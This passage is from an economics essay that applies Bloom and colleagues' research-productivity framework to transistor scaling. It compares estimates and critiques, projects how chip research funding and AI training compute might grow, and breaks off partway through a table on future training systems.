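| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and some newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, the same firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
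| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

Productivity falls in every row, but by very different amounts. The last two rows are weak evidence about the industry, because Intel was only three years old in 1971 and its research budget was bound to grow enormously if it survived. In the other rows, the result varies about threefold depending on what is counted.

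As a check, the published paper replaces transistor counts with the productivity of the semiconductor industry, meaning its output relative to the labour and capital it uses. Bui (2025), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides explaining the paper, reports that research productivity on this measure fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011, depending on which research spending is included. The decline is still large, though usually smaller than with transistor counts.

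The estimate also changed a lot before publication, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. A preliminary draft by Bloom and colleagues from January 2017 gives a 75-fold rise in research effort, and another draft from about that time gives a 25-fold rise. By September the figure was 18-fold.

### Beta and lambda

An 18-fold decline describes the past. To work out what different amounts of research would achieve, economists need a rule for how productivity changes as the technology improves. A common one is

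growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of the technology (such as the number of transistors on a chip), R is research effort, and α is a constant.

Beta (β) measures how fast further progress gets harder. If it is zero, progress gets no harder as the technology improves. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for chips at 0.2, by dividing the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% yearly growth in transistors. Each doubling of transistors divides research productivity by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling needs about 15% more researchers to take the same two years. Over the 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, this compounds to roughly the 18-fold decline in research productivity.

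Lambda (λ) measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as fast, perhaps because several teams solve the same problem.

The paper's main estimates assume that λ is one. Bloom and colleagues argue that their wage adjustment already accounts for falling talent, and that duplication should be less of a problem when research grows over decades than when it doubles in a year. They also note that economists disagree about the value of λ. Some think it could exceed one, because researchers learn from each other. With λ at 0.75, productivity in chip research falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, so it takes 14 years to halve.

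For many forecasts, the ratio of the two numbers is more useful than either alone. If a technology grows at a constant rate, the gain from extra research must exactly cancel the growing difficulty:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A.

Rearranging gives λ/β = growth of A / growth of R, which for chips is 35 / 6.8, or about 5.1. Each doubling of research effort therefore supported about five doublings of transistors. The totals give a similar ratio, since research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while transistors doubled 21.5 times.

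A steady trend fixes only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.75, β is about 0.15 and the ratio is still 5.1. But the value of λ also determines how strongly growth first responds to a sudden change in research effort.

### Why chips have a low beta and a steep fall in productivity

Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to farming, company sales and the US economy. Raising two to the power β shows how many times harder further growth becomes once the technology has doubled:

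| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Difficulty after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15× |
| Sales of companies followed over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1× |
| Cotton yields | 3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7× |
| Productivity of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11× |
| Soybean yields | 7.3% | 6.3 | 79× |
| Wheat yields | 6.1% | 6.8 | 111× |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 147× |

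The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Adding research on pests and weeds lowers the figures and makes β negative for cotton, which would mean progress got easier.

Chips have by far the lowest β in the table, but their research productivity fell faster each year than that of the US economy as a whole, because chips improved much faster. The yearly fall in research productivity is β times the yearly growth of the technology. That comes to 0.2 × 35%, or 7%, for chips and 3.4 × 1.5%, or about 5%, for the economy.

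Companies were willing to pay for this research because chips are useful almost everywhere. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so quickly that it was worth accepting ever lower returns per researcher. The rapid rise in effort lowered research productivity by advancing the technology to a point where further improvements were much harder to make.

The low β also reflects the choice of unit. Transistor counts can rise a millionfold, far more than corn yields can. Suppose a chip's usefulness doubles only when its transistor count rises a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. Measured by usefulness, β would then be ten times as high, at about 2, for the same research. So a β of 0.2 describes well how transistor counts responded to research, but it doesn't show that chips are inherently ten or thirty times easier to improve than crops.

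λ/β also depends on whether progress is measured by transistor count or density. From Intel's first microprocessor to Nvidia's Blackwell, density doubled about every 2.7 years, a continuous growth rate of 26% a year. With research effort growing at 6.8% a year, β for density is 0.26 and λ/β is 3.8. Using the ratio for transistor counts to forecast density would overestimate the progress from each doubling of research by about a third.

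### Returns to research on AI hardware

AI forecasters usually care more about price-performance than about transistor counts. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models the pace of AI progress, used GPU data from 2006 to 2022 to estimate the returns to hardware research, and put λ/β at about 5.2. GATE, a 2025 Epoch AI model that simulates how AI could affect the economy, uses this value for hardware research.

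A ratio of 5.2 means each doubling of research effort eventually makes hardware about 37 times as good (2^5.2). If effort grows by 5% a year, hardware can keep improving by 26% a year.

Davidson's ratio of 5.2 is reassuringly close to the 5.1 for transistor counts, but the two figures measure different things, and part of the match is probably luck. GPUs gained from smaller transistors and also from design changes, some of which engineers can make only once, such as the addition of matrix units during the period he studied. If such one-off gains made up a third of the growth in price-performance, the ratio for improvements that can continue would be about 3.5. A model that uses 5.2 for decades ahead assumes that designers will keep finding equally valuable design changes.

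### Is an equal percentage the right yardstick?

The economist Brad DeLong thought the whole comparison odd. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, points out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, whereas the first added only as much as there was to begin with. He saw nothing surprising in its taking 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the draft he read. (Two-year doublings would give 22 or 23 by 2017, not 25, but this doesn't affect his point.)

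*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows that the measured trend in research productivity depends on whether each idea is assumed to add a percentage or a fixed number of transistors. Some improvements naturally come as percentages. A design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor makes room for 11% more transistors, however many there were before. But if each idea adds a fixed number, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster by the end of that period, with only 18 times as many researchers.

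In their reply, printed with Guzey and colleagues' critique, the four economists agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because rising living standards depend on percentage growth. In the working paper, they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

The two sides accept the same history but judge it against different values of β. A β of zero means that a researcher always adds the same percentage to the number of transistors, and a β of one means that a researcher always adds the same number. The estimate of 0.2 lies between them, since each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971 but a much smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues call this "harder" because they compare it with a constant percentage, and DeLong objects because he would compare it with a constant number.

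Percentage growth is the right measure of whether Moore's law can continue, since a doubling is a percentage increase. But DeLong's objection counts against the broader conclusion that human inventiveness is running out, because an engineer who adds a billion transistors to a chip has hardly accomplished less than one who added a thousand.

### What else the research paid for

Chip companies also worked on speed, energy use and new kinds of products. If these took up a growing share of their research, comparing total research effort with transistor counts makes productivity look worse than it was.

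This is surely true to some extent. The narrow measure, which shows an 8-fold decline, removes only part of the problem, because a semiconductor patent can still concern a solar cell or a sensor. But only an extraordinary amount of hidden progress would reverse the result. According to Bui, the published paper's answer is that any alternative measure of progress would need a growth rate that itself doubled every 10 to 15 years, as research effort did. For chips, the growth rate would have had to rise 18-fold, from 35% to 630% a year, which is fast enough to double every 40 days.

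No measure of computing has grown nearly that fast. Measuring speed instead of transistor counts would make the decline steeper, because single-core speed grew much more slowly after Dennard scaling ended, while research effort kept rising. Even the price-performance of recent AI chips has grown about 49% a year, only slightly faster than transistor counts.

### Who counts as a chip researcher?

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the 18-fold rise could disappear under different assumptions. They made four adjustments:

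1. Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors, as the narrow measure does. The rise in effort drops from 18-fold to 8-fold.
2. Suppose half of the remaining semiconductor research now concerns things other than denser processors. The rise drops to 4-fold.
3. Suppose the typical researcher's ability slipped from the 99.75th percentile to the 99.25th, because the most gifted people went into software. From studies of mathematically talented young people, they infer that this could cut the number of ideas per person fourfold. Effort has then not risen at all.
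4. Suppose companies became so old and bureaucratic that each idea takes twice as many people. Allowing for that, finding ideas has become twice as easy.

They present this as a hypothetical exercise and call it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling really stayed constant. In their reply, the economists make the same appeal to common sense, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

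The first adjustment comes from the economists' own data, and the second is a reasonable guess. The third is much more doubtful. Research spending already gives less weight to people who earn less, and while Guzey and colleagues are right that pay probably doesn't track talent closely, a fourfold loss from half a percentile is a large effect to infer from studies of who earns doctorates and patents. The fourth describes falling research productivity rather than correcting the count of researchers, since a slower company needs more people for each improvement.

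Physics may not be the only reason research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards defensive research that protects their market position, and that cuts in publicly funded basic research may have contributed. If such causes are important, better management or policy could recover some of the lost productivity, which would not be possible if physics is the main cause.

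The choice of wage matters less. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented, so graduate pay may have risen more slowly than pay for researchers of a given ability. That would make research effort seem to have grown faster than it did. The economists got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead.

Disagreements about the count still have a large effect on forecasts. If transistor counts went through 21.5 doublings, λ/β is 21.5 divided by the number of times that effort doubled:

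| Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Basis | β if λ is 1 | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | First two adjustments by Guzey and colleagues | 0.09 | 10.8 |
| 8-fold | Narrow measure | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| 18-fold | Main estimate | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 26-fold | Broad measure, some firms halved | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 75-fold | Draft of January 2017 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The highest ratio is three times the lowest. For transistor counts, a ratio between about 4.5 and 7 seems most defensible, because that range covers the main estimate and the results from the reasonable ways of counting that the economists tried. Guzey and colleagues' second adjustment could raise the ratio, but nobody has measured how much semiconductor research goes into other products.

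### Innovations outside the transistor

Computing can also improve through inventions unrelated to putting more transistors on a chip. Guzey and colleagues observe that a similar study a century or two ago would have had to examine mechanical gears or electromechanical relays. It might have found that progress in each was getting harder, but it would have missed the arrival of the transistor.

Bloom made a similar point in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said individual areas obviously slow down, and the question was whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. To answer that, he and his co-authors look at the whole US economy, where the data should reflect new products as well as old ones. Research effort across the economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

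That evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips. It measures innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, and many things besides innovation affect this number. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. During those years the number of transistors in leading processors rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

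The record of AI chips is a better test for computing. Their price-performance has kept growing faster than transistor density, which partly supports the objection. Better algorithms have lowered the cost of AI further. So the 15% rise in difficulty with each doubling applies to transistors and may be quite wrong for computing as a whole.

But inventions outside the transistor need researchers too. The count of researchers at chip and equipment makers excludes research on algorithms, so it can't show whether these other gains took little research effort. Several of them, such as shorter number formats, are also one-off gains. Innovations outside the transistor can keep improving computing for as long as engineers find new ones, but the history of transistor improvements gives little indication of how long that will be.

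### The years since 2014

The series for chip research ends in 2014, before much of the slowdown in density growth. Later work has extended the method. According to the research blog Nintil, the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied it outside the United States in a 2020 follow-up. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020), which makes a case for federal funding, relates private research spending to Moore's law in one step of its appendix.

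A rough calculation shows why newer spending figures would be valuable. If density had been doubling every 2.7 years and then doubled every four years over the following decade, its growth rate would have dropped by a factor of about 1.5, but density would still have risen 5.7-fold in that decade.

If research effort doubled again during that decade, as it had in earlier ones, productivity fell about threefold. With λ at one, β is then ln 3 / ln 5.7, or about 0.6, more than twice the long-run value of 0.26 for density. Shrinking transistors would have become much harder than the old trend suggested, and a doubling of effort would support only about 1.6 doublings of density.

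If effort had instead stayed flat, productivity would have fallen only 1.5-fold, and β would be about 0.2. Then the difficulty of improving chips would be rising at roughly the old rate, and density growth would have slowed because the industry had stopped adding researchers. Flat effort is unlikely, given the demand for AI chips, but both cases fit the density figures equally well.

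## What happens when research effort stops growing

Moore's law kept its pace while the chip industry doubled its research effort about every ten years. Progress looked steady only because the industry kept adding more of a limited resource, so progress must slow once research effort stops growing. A coal mine can work the same way. As the seams get deeper, the owner hires more miners every year to dig out the same amount of coal, and output shows no sign of trouble until the town runs out of miners.

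A shortage of researchers is different from a physical limit, where extra researchers would achieve nothing. Companies can offset falling research productivity by adding researchers, as they did for over forty years, so falling productivity alone is not enough to cause a slowdown. One-off gains, such as shorter number formats, end because engineers have used them up, and a larger budget cannot repeat them.

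### Testing the argument for a slowdown

The argument that chip progress must slow has three premises:

1. Chips have improved at a steady percentage rate.
2. Keeping up that rate has taken ever more research.
3. Research on chips cannot grow faster than the economy and the workforce forever.

The first premise has held for transistor counts for fifty years but no longer holds for transistor density, which now takes three to five years to double. The slowdown may therefore already have begun.

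The third premise follows from arithmetic, but the limit is a long way off. Chip companies spent about $99 billion on research in 2023, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year while the world's workforce grew by 1%, chip research would reach 1% of world output after about 40 years and 100% in less than 120. Companies will obviously stop increasing research at this rate long before then, but the calculation doesn't show that they have to stop soon.

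The second premise is the weakest, because it assumes that the extra researchers caused the progress. A steady trend fixes only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be close to zero. In that case the extra researchers added almost nothing, and a flat research budget would not slow progress. The figures up to 2014 cannot rule this out, though it is hard to believe that competing companies wasted most of their research spending for forty years.

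Spending since then provides a rough test, because it grew more slowly for several years. Worldwide chip research spending was $56.0 billion in 2014, according to Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015), and $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. In 2023 it was about $99 billion, based on figures in DIGITIMES that put Taiwan's $14.2 billion at 14.4% of the world's spending.

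| Period | Growth in spending per year | Growth in effort per year, if pay rose 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 3.4% | about 0% |
| 2020–2023 | 13% | about 9% |
| 2014–2023 | 6.5% | about 3% |

On this estimate, research effort grew only about 1.3-fold in nine years, compared with more than 1.8-fold at the old pace. Density growth slowed in roughly the same period, as expected if it depends on rising research effort. But one slowdown is weak evidence, since shrinking transistors may also have become harder for physical reasons.

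With λ at one and research effort up 1.3-fold, β for density since 2014 is about 0.4, compared with 0.2 if effort had stayed flat and 0.6 if it had doubled. This estimate is still above the long-run value of 0.26. So companies added researchers more slowly, and each step also became harder than the old trend suggested. The estimate depends on how much pay is assumed to have risen, and the spending figures leave out equipment makers such as ASML.

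### How fast progress fades

The growth formula, with g for the growth rate, shows what a slowdown in research does:

g = α × R^λ × A^(−β).

If effort grows at a rate n, the extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty when

g = λn/β.

Growth drifts towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. With λ at one and β at 0.2, halving the growth rate of research effort eventually halves the growth rate of the technology.

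If effort stays flat, R^λ is a constant. Let g₀ be the growth rate on the day that effort stops growing, and measure A relative to its level on that day. Then g = g₀ × A^(−β). The quantity A^β grows at a rate of βg, so it increases by βg × A^β a year, which equals βg₀. Because this is a constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year:

A^β = 1 + βg₀t.

Solving for A and for its growth rate gives

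A(t) = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β) and g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t).

A technology that improves 1.4-fold a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, has a continuous growth rate g₀ of ln 1.4, or 0.336. With β at 0.2, βg₀ is 0.067. After ten years of flat research effort, the growth rate is 0.336 / (1 + 10 × 0.067) = 0.336 / 1.67, or 0.20, which is a 1.22-fold improvement a year. The total gain over the decade is 1.67⁵, or about 13-fold. The table compares this with other rates of growth in research effort, with λ at one.

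| Yearly growth in effort | Yearly gain after 10 years | Total gain in 10 years | Yearly gain after 20 years | Total gain in 20 years | Yearly gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (the old trend) | 1.40× | 29× | 1.40× | 840× | 1.40× |
| 3% | 1.29× | 18× | 1.24× | 190× | 1.16× |
| 1% | 1.24× | 15× | 1.18× | 96× | 1.05× |
| 0% | 1.22× | 13× | 1.15× | 71× | fades towards 1× |
| −2% | 1.19× | 11× | 1.11× | 42× | fades towards 1× |

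Progress slows gradually because the existing researchers keep working. After one year of flat effort, the yearly gain drops only from 1.40-fold to 1.37-fold, which would be hard to notice in real data. The growth rate takes 15 years to halve and another 30 to halve again. Twenty years of flat effort produce as much progress as 12.7 years on the old trend. Because the lost growth compounds, the technology is then only about a twelfth as good as it would have been.

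If research effort stays flat, the technology can still improve without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If effort shrinks by 2% a year, the total gain cannot exceed about 1,600-fold, even if more is physically possible.

A physical ceiling would slow progress further. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, growth from research is multiplied by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀),

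where H is hardware price-performance, H₀ its starting value and H_max its physical maximum. The factor falls from one to zero as hardware approaches the maximum, which Epoch AI sets at 100,000 times the starting value. By the time hardware is 13 times better, this ceiling cuts growth by 22%, whereas ten years of flat effort cut it by 40% in the example above. The ceiling is probably too generous, because it assumes four-bit arithmetic while the starting value is for 16-bit arithmetic. A like-for-like maximum would be about 10,000 times the starting value, and the cut would be 28%. So for the first decade or so, a halt in research growth would probably matter more than the physical maximum.

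### The same history, a different future

*GATE* has a β of only 0.077 for hardware. With that value, a technology that initially improves 1.4-fold a year still improves 1.31-fold a year after ten years of flat research effort and 1.25-fold a year after twenty. The total improvement is about 20-fold over ten years and 225-fold over twenty, and the growth rate takes 39 years to halve instead of 15.

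Both values of β fit the past about equally well. Bloom and colleagues combine a β of 0.2 with a λ of one, and Epoch AI combines 0.077 with a λ of 0.4 for research labour. The ratio λ/β is about five in both cases, so both pairs predict about the same growth as long as effort keeps growing at its old rate. When effort is flat, R^λ is constant and already included in g₀, so λ drops out and how quickly growth fades depends only on βg₀.

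On a steady trend, βg₀ equals λn, where n is the rate at which research effort used to grow. Once effort stops growing, the growth rate of transistor counts therefore takes 1/(λn) years to halve. If effort grew by 6.8% a year and λ is one, that is about 15 years, whether one counts transistors per chip or per square millimetre. If λ is lower, the extra researchers mattered less, so progress slows less when companies stop adding them.

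Epoch AI's lower β has little evidence behind it. The λ of 0.4 comes mainly from Stockfish, a chess program, because Epoch AI had by far the best data on it. Dividing 0.4 by the hardware ratio of 5.2 gives a β of 0.077, and Epoch AI allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction. Nobody has measured λ for chip research directly. With λ at 0.75, the alternative that Bloom and colleagues tried, growth would take about 20 years to halve. Between 15 and 20 years seems a better guess than 39, but the slowdown could be much gentler if λ is as low for chips as it was for chess.

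### Does all science turn exponential resources into linear progress?

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general version of the argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, but thought physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He concluded that science needs exponentially growing resources to make linear progress, and that it will slow as those resources dwindle.

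Chollet supports this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each and choose whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline. He applies the same model to paradigm shifts, the rare ideas that open up new fields, and argues that these also get harder to find.

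But his numbers don't fall exponentially. If they did, each researcher would have the same fraction of the previous one's impact, so 801 and 310 would be followed by 120, not 246. The combined impact of the first one, two and three researchers is 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which grows roughly in proportion to the square root of their number (that would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387). The model's equations give the same square-root rule until the field has yielded about two thirds of its total impact.

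This changes the conclusion, because the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. If the number of researchers who have worked in a field grows by 6% a year, their combined impact grows by 3% a year. In the growth formula, Chollet's simulation has a β of 2 and a λ of 1, so progress is much harder to sustain than for transistors but slightly easier than for cotton yields. Progress becomes linear or slower only when a field is running out of discoveries altogether.

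Part of the disagreement also comes from the choice of unit. As research effort grew exponentially, the number of transistors grew exponentially too, but the number of doublings grew linearly, at one every two years. Someone who counts each doubling as one step forward would see linear progress in chips, much as Chollet does in physics. He notes that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of algorithms was only a few times broader.

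Chollet wrote that he had no data and told readers to treat his model as something from "a random blog". He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as evidence. His practical warning is more robust than his model, because for any β above zero, progress slows when resources stop growing.

### How much more money could go into chip research?

Almost all the money for chip research comes from companies. Chip manufacturers in the United States did $47.4 billion of research in 2021, and companies paid for $45.5 billion of it, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. So research budgets depend mainly on companies' sales and the share of those sales they spend on research.

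American chip companies increased their research spending by about 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). Their sales grew almost as fast, at 6.7% a year, so most of the extra research money came from a growing market. In 2024 they spent $70.0 billion on research, or 22% of sales, which the association describes as among the highest shares of any American industry. Companies could raise this share further, but doubling it to 44% would provide only about ten years of growth at the old rate, and few businesses could afford it.

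The share of sales that American chip companies spend on research has recently fallen. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that they spent a record $76.8 billion on research in 2025. Their sales rose by a third to $425 billion, so the share dropped to 18%. If they had kept it at 22%, they would have spent about $17 billion more.

AI is behind much of the jump in sales. AI chips, including memory and networking parts, made up nearly a third of all chip sales in 2025, according to Gartner (2026), and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 35% of the industry's growth. LaRocca gives a forecast of $1.5 trillion in worldwide chip sales for 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. DIGITIMES reports that chip companies worldwide spent 17.7% of their sales on research in 2023. If they spent the same share of $1.5 trillion, they would spend $266 billion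 on research, 2.7 times as much as in 2023.

Experience suggests that research will grow much less than sales. American companies raised research spending by only 10% in 2025, when sales rose by 34%. They may not want to hire people for decades of work when the boom could end in a few years.

Most of the new money may also go into chip design rather than smaller transistors. TechSpot reports that the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, up 17%. Nvidia, which designs chips, raised its budget by 47% to $12.5 billion, while TSMC, which manufactures them, raised its budget by 8.8% to $6.36 billion. In dollars, Nvidia's increase was nearly eight times as large. Spending on design should improve the price-performance of AI chips more than transistor density.

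TSMC is spending far more on factories than on research. It plans $60–64 billion of capital spending in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's US$100 billion bet*), almost ten times its 2024 research budget. Most of that money buys more production with existing technology, but some reaches research indirectly because equipment makers use part of their revenue to develop new machines.

### New countries and new companies

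Chip companies outside the United States spend a smaller share of their sales on research. The 2025 *Factbook* gives these shares:

| Headquarters | Research as a share of sales | Share of world chip sales in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.7% | 50.4% |
| South Korea | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| Taiwan | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Europe | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| China | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| Japan | 5.7% | 8.2% |

The American figure is lower than 22% because it comes from a different survey. If companies in every other country matched the American share, worldwide research spending would rise by about 26%. At the old pace, spending grew by that much in three or four years.

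China could add more research effort by expanding its chip industry. Its companies accounted for only about 2% of the world's chip research in 2023, according to DIGITIMES, while TechInsights' *Americas’ Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* puts the share of companies based in the Americas at about 62%. The Chinese figure may be too low, because state laboratories and companies that design chips only for their own products are easy to miss. If Chinese companies spent as much on research as American ones, the world total would rise by about 60%, which is equal to seven years' growth at the old pace.

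But not all of that would advance the technology. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they have to spend part of their budgets rediscovering what other companies already know. Such duplication lowers λ. The work could still advance the technology if Chinese engineers found a cheaper way to make dense chips and others then copied it.

These possibilities add up to a fairly large reserve:

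| Change | Effect on research spending | Years of growth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries match the American research share | 1.26× | 3 |
| Chinese companies spend as much as American ones | 1.6× | 7 |
| Sales reach $1.5 trillion and companies keep spending 17.7% on research | 2.7× | 15 |
| All three | 5.4× | 25 |

The total is on the high side because it leaves out rising wages and is based on the assumptions that the boom in sales lasts and that the three changes are independent. Each change would also happen only once, so they would delay the slowdown but not prevent it.

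### Will there be enough engineers?

More money brings more research only if companies can find people to do it. When engineers are scarce, companies bid for the same people and some of the extra money goes into higher pay. Epoch AI allows for this in *GATE* by assuming that doubling spending raises research labour only 1.27-fold (2^0.35). On that assumption, the 5.4-fold rise in spending would give only 1.8 times as much research labour.

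This also affects how much growth companies can buy. The ratio of about five between progress and research applies to labour. For money, λ in *GATE* is 0.14, so the ratio is 0.14 / 0.077, or only 1.8. To keep hardware improving at *GATE*'s starting rate of 27.5% a year, companies would have to increase research spending by about 15% a year, more than twice the rate between 2014 and 2023.

Companies already complain about a shortage of skilled workers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* projects that by 2030 the American chip industry will be short of 67,000 technicians, computer scientists and engineers, about a fifth of the 345,000 people it employs directly. The association lobbies for public money to train workers and for easier immigration, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. It also expects the whole American economy to be short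 of 1.4 million people with such skills, so higher pay won't easily draw the missing workers from other industries.

Taiwan has similar difficulties even though its research budget is growing quickly. *Taiwan’s R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's research spending across all fields rose by 8.5% in 2025 to about $35 billion. People with master's degrees do most of the technology research, and academics told Chuang that PhD students trained in Taiwan are generally weaker at research. Training good researchers takes much longer than increasing a budget, which a country can do in a year.

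Chip research could employ many more people. At $150,000 per researcher per year, $99 billion pays for about 660,000 researchers, out of a global workforce of more than three billion. Many countries could educate far more engineers than they do, and chip companies could attract people from other fields. The number of researchers could therefore grow faster than the population for decades, but not forever, because the share of people who become engineers can't exceed 100%.

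After that, the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as the population. This is a central result of the growth models of the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. The world's population is growing by slightly less than 1% a year, and the rate is falling. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, research effort that grows by 1% a year lets a technology improve by about 5% a year, which doubles it every 14 years. If the population eventually shrinks, the number of researchers may shrink too, and only more productive researchers or substitutes for them could then keep research effort growing.

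Chip companies are already looking for such substitutes. In KPMG's *Global semiconductor industry outlook 2026*, a survey of industry executives, 66% of companies said they planned to use AI to make their workforce more productive.

Money from AI is probably the most important new resource for chip research over the next few years. LaRocca cites a forecast that companies and governments will invest more than $4 trillion in AI data centres through 2028, with up to $2.8 trillion of it going to chips. If chipmakers spent 18% of that revenue on research, they would spend about $500 billion, enough for five years at the 2023 level. But chip research would then depend on a single group of customers. If those customers stopped increasing their spending on AI, chip companies would lose much of the revenue growth that could pay for more researchers.

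## AI compute growth once spending stops rising

An AI developer that doubles its budget can have twice as many chips within a year or two, whereas chip research takes many years to reach a product. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Chips improve much more slowly, so most of the growth has come from buying more of them and running them for longer.

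### Where the growth came from

The simplest way to divide the growth starts with the budget:

training compute = spending × price-performance.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance has recently grown about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 3.7-fold a year. This is somewhat less than the fivefold growth in training compute, but both estimates are rough enough to explain the difference. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared by counting doublings. Spending doubled 1.32 times a year and price-performance 0.58 times, so spending supplied about 70% of the growth.

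A count of the hardware gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI measured three trends in large training runs since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for 73% of the growth in compute. But runs can't keep getting longer, because later runs with newer chips and better algorithms overtake a run that lasts too long. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers buy chips even faster.

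So far, AI compute has grown mostly because companies have added more hardware. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More hardware therefore contributed a factor of three a year, and more efficient hardware only about 1.3. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so each chip was only about 20% faster on average.

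Another breakdown starts with the factories. It comes from a reader's comment on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay by Vladimir Nesov about the limits of AI scaling:

training compute = chip output × computing per unit area × share of chips used in one run × running time.

Chip output here means the area of silicon made into AI chips. The table compares the commenter's estimates for the three years after 2025 with recent data.

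| Factor | Commenter's estimate per year | Recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | 1.65× | about 2.2× |
| Computing per unit area | 1.35× | about 1.13× |
| Share of chips used in one run | 1.5× | about 2×, including longer runs |
| Training compute | 3.3× | 5× |

The recent figures are rough. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. With number formats held fixed, Blackwell was 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but used twice as much silicon, so computing per unit area rose by only about a quarter in two years. That leaves a factor of 2.2 a year for growth in the total area of silicon sold. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and dividing that by the 2.5-fold growth in capacity leaves a factor of two for training runs that use a larger share of the chips and last longer.

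Two of these factors include gains that can happen only once. The commenter estimated that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's output on its newest nodes, so AI companies could take over capacity that used to make phone and computer chips. Once they have done so, AI chip output can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories. A single training run's share of the world's AI chips can't exceed 100%, and in practice it must stop growing well before that.

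### 2,000-fold in six years, then in 23

Nesov worked out what happens to the largest training systems if AI isn't profitable enough for spending to keep rising.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Combined speed (FLOP per second) | Compute for one model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | | 7.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
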